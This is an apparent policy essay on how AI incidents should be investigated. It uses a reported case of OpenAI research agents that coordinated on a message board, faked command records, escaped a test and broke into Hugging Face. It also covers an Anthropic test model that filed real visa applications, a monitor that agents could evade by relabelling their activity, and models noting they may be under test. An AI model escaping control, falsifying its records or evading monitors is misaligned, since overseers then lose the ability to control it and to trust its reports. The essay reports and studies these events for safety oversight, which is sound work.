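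Boeing and the FAA had used an established route for certifying new versions of old aircraft, which mainly requires the maker to show that the changed parts, and whatever they affect, meet current rules. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, as the law allowed. The reviewers found that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, so officials knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. They warned that an aircraft could meet every applicable rule and still be unsafe.

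Before the aircraft flew again, the FAA required MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots.

There was also wrongdoing. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A review of certification procedures explains why the FAA was so easy to deceive, but prosecutors were better placed to establish the deception. Looking for causes first would have been a mistake if it had meant that fault was never assigned.

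These three cases were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how often disasters happen despite compliance. But in these cases, investigators who stopped once they had found compliance would have missed most of the useful lessons.

### How US aviation separates investigation from liability

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States. It can issue subpoenas, determine the probable cause, and recommend changes. It cannot fine anyone or make rules, because those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration. NTSB regulations state that its investigations have no adverse parties and do not determine liability or blame.

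Federal law reinforces this by barring the Board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Its investigators' factual reports are admissible, and the investigators can give depositions about facts they gathered, but they may not give opinions on the cause or testify in court. A bereaved family's lawyers can therefore use the data from a flight recorder, but they need their own experts to argue whose fault the crash was. If the authorities determine that someone may have caused a crash intentionally, the FBI takes the lead in the investigation.

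Aviation has a separate system for near misses, which grew out of a missed warning. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which told its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

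The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares anything. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

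Evidence from Denmark suggests that protection of this kind increases reporting. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, Danish air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year of a confidential, non-punitive system, compared with about 15 the year before. But the law that set up the system also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

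AI companies also have some near misses to report. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website because the practice form would not load. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that none were processed and that Anthropic itself told the government. Days later, the White House's AI task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

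GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, including those during training and internal use, and sharing the lessons across the industry. It would be difficult to copy the anonymity NASA gives pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots and only a handful of leading AI companies. A report about a thousand agents escaping from a test would identify its source even without a name.

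### The METR and Redwood inquiry

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, carried out the closest thing to an accident investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI asked for it and agreed the terms on July 29. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

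The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts of agents' work and had 285 by the second visit. But when they traced a sample of the agents' messages, they found that most of the activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check, put the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited them back to see about 1,200 more. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. The investigators did not learn until then that some agents had successfully faked the records of commands they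 ran. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the extra data, but it was free to stop after the first two days.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. They warned that the model was often unreliable, that they had probably missed some of its errors, and that its biases may have influenced their impressions.

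The limits on scope were more serious. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the review period as July 7 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI's official window opened on June 26, but nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. They agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI added the last question.

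Every other question was out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked, how the misbehaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. The investigators could explain in detail why about 700 agents joined the attack. Although June 27 fell within the period under investigation, they could not examine why staff let the test continue that day, which is where Dekker or Vaughan would have started.

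The dates also excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until July 19. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that at least one model in that attack belonged to the Astra family, though not the version OpenAI meant to release. Outsiders have therefore not examined the part of the incident closest to OpenAI's next product.

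OpenAI's own report does not fill the gap. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. But *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the report for containing almost nothing about the thinking and decisions inside the company. The criticism is fair because OpenAI does not explain what the staff who saw the message board thought it meant.

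| | NTSB | METR and Redwood inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The Board, under a duty set by Congress | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Evidence | Subpoenas, wreckage and recorders | Data and interviews that OpenAI agreed to provide |
| Scope | Chosen by the Board; can include managers and regulators | Seven questions about the models and the test, within dates chosen by OpenAI |
| Control of the report | Board members vote on it; companies may submit proposed findings | Investigators wrote it; OpenAI commented on drafts and could redact non-public information |
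| Funding | Congress | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models |
| Use in lawsuits | The Board's report is barred from suits for damages | No comparable protection |

OpenAI used its power over the text to limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the investigators' private report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings. Their candour is a reason to trust them, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next inquiry is not independent in the way the NTSB is.

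A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to grant "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", or the law to require it.

The NTSB, too, relies on the companies it investigates, including manufacturers and airlines, for technical help. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study from around 2000, warned that this creates conflicts of interest when large lawsuits are likely. But the NTSB can discipline these companies. In June 2024, after Boeing discussed an open investigation with journalists, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena any records it needed.

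Voluntary terms can be better than OpenAI's. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms deal with much of the problem of editorial control, but they are still voluntary.

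Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that by September, some experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate such incidents. Europe has no equivalent yet. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the break-in, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

### Does this let companies off?

A company that has caused serious harm would rather discuss what it learned than whether it was at fault. It could describe every failure as a lesson, delay publication until public attention has faded, and claim that punishment would make it less open. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley's case for liability at a hearing on September 30: "if you break it, you pay for it". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear.

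People who want causes found before fault is assigned can accept Hawley's principle. In aviation, airlines and manufacturers pay compensation after crashes, and the FAA can penalise them, while the NTSB investigates the cause. Boeing's agreement with prosecutors over the 737 MAX came to more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and technical reviews still changed how the FAA certifies aircraft.

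The same has begun to happen in AI. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, Liu reported. The group is seeking a court order against unauthorised access to other people's systems rather than damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". At the hearing, METR's president told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Courts also need this information, whichever body collects it.

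Deciding what to protect is difficult. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes safe harbours that would shield companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI wants to pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports and to specify which data developers must preserve. If a safe harbour covered the incident as well as the report, a company could escape a lawsuit by reporting the incident quickly. NASA's scheme avoids this by excluding accidents and crimes.

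A sensible rule for AI would protect what people tell investigators and the investigators' conclusions about the cause, but leave logs, alerts and earlier emails open to courts. California's Evidence Code already does something similar for repairs by barring claimants from using later safety improvements to prove that a defendant was negligent. Copying the NTSB's rule word for word would not be enough, because it applies to suits for damages, while California is suing OpenAI for penalties and court orders.

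Even with such a line, running both processes at once would make witnesses somewhat less candid, because lawyers tell them to say little while a case is pending. The staff who were on call on June 27 could probably explain in an hour why the test seemed safe to continue, but they have good reason not to while California's lawsuit is under way and they have no protection for what they say.

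## How much a harmful outcome says about a framework

The three views differ on what a harm proves. Someone who judges a company only by its own rules would say it proves nothing, since a company can follow good rules and still be unlucky. A critic who also judges the framework will probably see the harm as a strong sign that the framework was inadequate. An accident investigator would see it mainly as a reason to investigate. Who is right depends on how often an adequate framework should allow such a harm, and companies have not said how often that is.

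### What one harm does to the odds

Suppose a company's AI agents have a 1% chance each year of breaking into another business under an adequate framework, and a 20% chance under an inadequate one. Suppose also that an investigator initially thinks the company's framework is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate.

Among 1,000 companies in this position, 500 would have adequate frameworks and 500 would not. In a year, the harm would occur at about 5 of the companies with adequate frameworks and 100 of the others. If an investigator knows only that a company is one of these 105, the chance that its framework was adequate is 5 in 105, or about 5%, down from 50% before the investigator learned of the harm.

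But if "adequate" had meant a 10% yearly chance of the harm, the harm would occur at 50 companies with adequate frameworks and 100 with inadequate ones, so the chance that a framework is adequate would fall only to 33%. The same event leads to a different estimate only because the meaning of "adequate" has changed.

A year without harm is much weaker evidence than a harmful outcome. With the 1% figure, 495 of the 500 adequate companies get through the year without harm, but so do 400 of the 500 inadequate ones. The chance that a company is adequate therefore rises from 50% to only about 55%, and it would take about 14 such years to offset the evidence from one harm.

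Starting beliefs matter as well, which helps explain why a company and its critics can look at the same event and stay far apart.

| Chance the framework is adequate, before the event | After one harm, if "adequate" means 1% a year | After one harm, if "adequate" means 10% a year | After a year without harm, if "adequate" means 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 55% |
| 90% | 31% | 82% | 92% |
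| 99% | 83% | 98% | 99% |

Reviewers count quiet periods in a company's favour. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. With the figures above, six quiet weeks would raise the chance of adequacy from 50% to only 50.6%. METR had somewhat stronger grounds than this calculation suggests, because it was also watching for dramatic new demonstrations of the model's abilities, which would probably appear sooner than a disaster. For the rarest catastrophes, though, a clean record provides almost no evidence of adequacy. If an adequate framework allows a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year and an inadequate one 1 in 500, a year without harm raises the chance of adequacy from 50% to about 50.05%.

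All these figures apply only if the company followed its framework. If it skipped a required safeguard, the harm may have been just as likely under a good framework as under a bad one, in which case it is almost no evidence of whether the framework was good. Investigators therefore have to find out first whether the company complied, even if they care only about adequacy.

### Has any company stated its tolerance?

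Some industries have a figure for this calculation. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying). *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) stresses that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets this limit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

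Such a figure makes an accident much easier to interpret. Under the aviation limit, the chance of a failure of this kind in a million total flight hours is about 1 in 1,000. If a new type of aircraft has such a failure within its first million hours, either the airline was extremely unlucky or the design did not meet the limit.

No AI company's framework had a comparable figure in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the twelve it graded combined a severity with a probability, and none described how the company had decided what to accept. A few companies had given a severity or a probability but not both. For misuse, xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but did not say what probability it would accept. Google DeepMind wrote that its misalignment thresholds had no explicit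 criteria for accepting risk because they were exploratory.

The two leading companies' newer documents have the same gap. In its legal framework of May 2026, OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It does not publish a limit that those estimates must stay below.

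Anthropic rates its risks in words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that two of the four ratings got worse that month, though neither rose above "low". Anthropic revised the rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap, unnoticed for eleven months, in the classifiers that catch dangerous requests. Readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk is higher than it had believed, but they can't tell whether one serious incident in ten years would be consistent with "low".

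Many developers also judge their models by marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that they choose different baselines, which makes a harm even harder to interpret. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack but could have got the same help from a rival's model, the attack is consistent with a marginal risk of zero. Investigators would first have to work out what would have happened without the model.

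Companies have a fair reason not to copy aviation, since nobody can yet estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe to one part in a billion. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends numerical tolerances only "in the long term". But a company could already state how often it would accept a smaller harm, such as its agents getting into someone else's computers. Even a crude figure like "less than once in ten years" would give investigators a standard to compare events against.

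### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Even with a stated tolerance, investigators would have trouble judging what a company should have expected, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. *Hindsight bias* describes five groups of students. Fischhoff told four of the groups that the conflict had ended, each with a different outcome, and did not tell the fifth how it ended. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those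 who thought the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff named this effect "creeping determinism", which PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) explains as a tendency to see reported outcomes as relatively inevitable.

Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderately large effect (0.60 standard deviations). One of the failures found no significant difference in its sample, which does not show that there is no effect. The bias is probably real, but an investigator should not assume it is large in every case.

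Outcomes also affect judgements when the odds are known. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students rated other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything relevant that the surgeon knew, yet they rated the thinking behind the same decision as better when the patient lived. The first study had only 20 participants, but a replication with 692, reported in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), also found the bias. So a company that published an honest 1% risk estimate might still be judged more harshly if the harm occurred.

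*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports the experiment closest to a lawsuit. In it, 76 Stanford students watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. One group, acting as a planning committee, decided in advance whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood and had to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

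| Group | Judgement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before any flood | The city should hire the operator | 24% (6 of 25) |
| After a flood | The city is liable for not hiring one | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| After a flood, with a warning about hindsight | The city is liable for not hiring one | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

About three quarters of the planners made a choice that most of the jurors found negligent. The judge's warning to think of other ways events could have gone made practically no difference. The study is limited because its participants were students who did not deliberate as a jury would and were not told about the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that the planners might have been the ones in error, if people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. However, *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that knowing the outcome also biased professional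 judges who assessed negligence in a criminal case.

Part of such a shift can be rational. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is either 4% or 14%, with both equally plausible. The average is 9%, which is below the cut-off, so the operator is not worth hiring. A flood in the first winter makes 14% the likelier figure and raises the juror's average to about 12%, which is above the cut-off. The flood is real evidence about the river, but the city could not have had it beforehand. *Hindsight Evidence*, in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have failed to think systematically about outcomes as evidence of earlier risk or of the quality of a decision. A harm can therefore be good evidence that a safety framework's rules were too weak without being good evidence that anyone was at fault for writing them.

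Reducing the bias is difficult. Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier studies in which rewards, urging people to try harder and telling them about the bias all failed. Having people state reasons why events might have turned out differently reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results from a different jury instruction, so other wordings may work even though the one in the drawbridge study failed.

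The surest method is to hide the outcome from the people judging the decision. That is impossible for a famous incident, but a company could do it for less well-known ones. For example, it could give reviewers the files on ten decisions to restart a test, with each file ending on the day of the decision, and not tell them which tests went wrong.

### Judging each decision on its date

Given this research, it is fair to judge each decision by what the company knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. Investigators would write out that information, leaving out anything learned later, before discussing whether the decision was reasonable.

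The words "could cheaply have found out" are there because a company would otherwise benefit from not looking. An inquiry counts as cheap if it takes little effort relative to the harm it might prevent. An hour reading a server's logs qualifies if it might prevent a million dollars of damage, whereas a six-month study usually does not. Investigators also have to distinguish what the company knew from what each team knew. If one team knew of a danger and did not tell another, it is unfair to blame the second team for not knowing, but the company did know, and passing on the message would have taken very little effort.

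Three decisions in the Hugging Face incident show how the test works. In late May, the team that noticed the agents' message board could easily have warned the security leaders, but the messages known then were mostly requests for files and information. On June 27, a check of the shared service's accounts might have shown the responders that agents already controlled it. By the restart on July 7, OpenAI had found that takeover and blocked the route that allowed it. The case for the "only in hindsight" reading is that the agents then escaped through a separate flaw that OpenAI did not know about, and that even one of the outside investigators wrote a post entitled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The case for the "foreseeable" reading, which California takes in its lawsuit, is that agents that had beaten one set of controls were likely to try the next, so nobody had to predict the flaw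 or the victim. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, but these count against OpenAI only if it knew of them by July 7. The "foreseeable" reading is the stronger one for the restart, at least for another escape onto the internet. It is weaker for May and June, and nobody could reasonably have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

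### Writing down the risk in advance

Much of this argument would be unnecessary if OpenAI had a risk estimate from July 7. Suppose someone had put the chance of an agent reaching the internet during the new tests at 2%, and had written that staff should stop the tests if agents began exchanging messages again. The agents built a new message board on July 8, so under that rule any staff who saw it would have had to stop the tests three days before the break-in began. If the estimate had been 30%, OpenAI would have found it hard to defend restarting the tests. If nobody had made an estimate, investigators could ask why not.

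OpenAI already promises, in its legal framework, to record the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might fail. To be useful in a dispute, such a record needs a date, a probability and warning signs specific enough for an outsider to recognise. It should also include objections. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic won't be able to dismiss this criticism as hindsight if a harm of that kind occurs.

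A single estimate of a 2% risk is hard to prove wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but many estimates are easier to check together. If a company gives each of 100 tests a 2% chance of an escape, it should expect about two escapes, and ten would show that its estimates were far too low.

Near misses would help even more, because they are common enough to count. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. Suppose an adequate framework leads to an average of one near miss a year and an inadequate one to five. If the framework initially had a 50% chance of being adequate, a year with five near misses would lower that chance to about 2%. A year with none would raise it to about 98%, provided that the company's monitoring was good enough to catch near misses.

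A company's lawyers may advise against writing any of this down, since a plaintiff could show the jury a memo estimating a 5% chance of a break-in. Courts and regulators could weaken that incentive by treating a missing estimate as worse than a high one.

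## Whether outsiders can judge a framework before harm occurs

If nobody can tell in advance whether a safety framework is good enough, only compliance can be checked before harm occurs. There would then be no alternative to judging a company only by its own rules. Critics of that approach therefore need to show that outsiders can recognise a weak framework while there is still time to fix it. So far, outsiders have been fairly good at finding weaknesses in particular safeguards and arguments, but much worse at rating whole frameworks.

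### Grading the documents

The easiest method is to read the frameworks and grade them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two concern effectiveness, which is close to adequacy: how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it, and whether it allows for uncertainty. Three concern adherence, or compliance: how hard the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to meet them, and whether the staff responsible have enough power. The last two, transparency and outside scrutiny, fall under a separate category, assurance, which covers whether anyone else can check.

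The grades in the paper are only samples. Alaga and colleagues suggested that real graders could fill in surveys, revise their grades after a workshop, or carry out audits with access to confidential information. They warned that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, so graders may disagree. The most important criterion for adequacy, whether a framework would keep risk acceptable, is also the hardest to grade from a document. A grader has to know whether models below the framework's thresholds are safe, and the companies themselves struggle to establish that.

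*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a late-2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 practices taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on how fully it committed the company to each practice. Vague promises, such as "we may consider", scored lower than firm ones.

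Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision for each practice from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%. This is some evidence about adequacy, because most companies had promised much less than their competitors had shown to be possible. Every company scored 10% or less on having a process for discovering previously unidentified kinds of risk.

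One researcher gave the initial scores in three areas, and another gave them in governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it can't show how closely two teams working separately would agree. The study also discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

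The ranking depends heavily on the weights. The study counts its four areas equally, and one of them is governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who audits them. Leaving governance out changes the order at the top:

| Company | Overall score | Average of the other three areas |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
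| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

Someone who wants to know which company is safer will get different answers from different graders. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also rated Google DeepMind higher. These last two projects count things like safety research and reports on individual models, so the different rankings do not show that anyone graded badly.

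Even a perfectly consistent score would measure only what a company has written. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. A company could also score well and then break its promises. xAI committed to sharing test results, then released the model Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish them.

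OpenAI had the second-highest score, 33%, and its agents broke into Hugging Face about seven months after the study came out. The break-in shows why readers should not treat the score as an estimate of how safe OpenAI is, but it does not discredit the score, because a company that runs many agents has more opportunities for an accident. Scores also go out of date. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026.

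### Safety cases

A safety case gives outsiders more to assess than a framework does, because they can look for the weakest step in its argument.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In industries such as aerospace, engineers start the safety case when they start developing the system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly discussed a justification written once the developer has tested a finished model and wants to release it. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

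They also find faults in how the arguments are constructed. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. This creates a risk of what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a document rubber-stamps a decision, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

Anthropic's Samuel Bowman had dealt with some of these problems in practice before the critique appeared. His *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) describes a 60-page report on the risk that the company's model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage. Anthropic called the document a "risk report" because "safety case" suggests a level of rigour that AI safety does not have yet.

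The team had meant to make three independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that Anthropic would catch it if it tried. None was strong enough. Without monitoring, the model could already do considerable harm. The team was fairly sure that the model had no hidden malign intentions but could not rule out rare failures, and neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the monitoring they would need. So the team listed nine routes to a catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights, and used a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each route was unlikely.

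The team spent most of its time asking people who would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. The work took about six months and involved conversations with hundreds of people. The team discovered that a file permissions problem, which nobody had been tracking, mattered for two or three of the nine routes.

That discovery is a good reply to the charge of paper safety, since someone filling in a form would probably not have made it. But Feakins and colleagues are right about timing. Anthropic published the report about five months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale, too late for its findings to affect the release. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, which apply safety cases to training, are closer to engineering practice in other industries.

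### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments, and its reviewers could say whether they found the arguments convincing. They were therefore judging the adequacy of Anthropic's case for particular models, though not of its whole framework.

METR (2025) reviewed the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR disputed some details but accepted the conclusion. According to Bowman, METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, saw a longer, unredacted version of the report, and could request information from many parts of the company.

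The next reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found the reasoning weak in several places. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how likely the company's alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. Anthropic had given METR one version of the report in February and another on March 3, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the later one.

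In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about the risk from automated research. METR published the criticism without waiting for harm to occur, and this is the best example so far of an outsider judging adequacy in advance. The evidence available to METR included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

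But METR could not make Anthropic do anything about it. Such reviews are also not routine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report.

METR's freedom to publish has also varied. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post (METR, 2026). It could publish a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without their approval. But the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR offered companies a "silent exit" and contested relatively few redactions. If companies can leave such a study without the public learning about it, those that stay may be the ones with the least to hide.

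METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but if reviewers are stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, the company will look safer than it is.

### Testing safeguards from inside the company

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. One monitor checked only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could avoid this monitor completely by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that outsiders should work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. METR said some of the flaws it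 found would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure in detail.

Such findings rebut much of the claim that nobody can judge adequacy in advance. METR could see that Anthropic's monitor was inadequate because an agent could switch it off, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe or waiting for an agent to exploit the flaw. A compliance review might have missed the flaw, because Anthropic could have been running the monitor exactly as promised.

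Assessors can also observe behavior during training that the finished model no longer shows. In one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later learn to omit such thoughts from its written reasoning, and anyone who tests only the released version would then miss them.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a permanent presence at AI companies, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a banking regulator keeps staff at the largest American banks all year round. Inspectors who stay for years may become too friendly with the people they inspect, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that co-workers based elsewhere periodically review the inspectors' findings.

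Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host such a team. In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab).

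Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work.

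Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. The staff Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused.

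Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was used only internally, so if Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, the public would not hear of it from Transluce. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the unredacted findings and could act on them.

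Apollo, by contrast, can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

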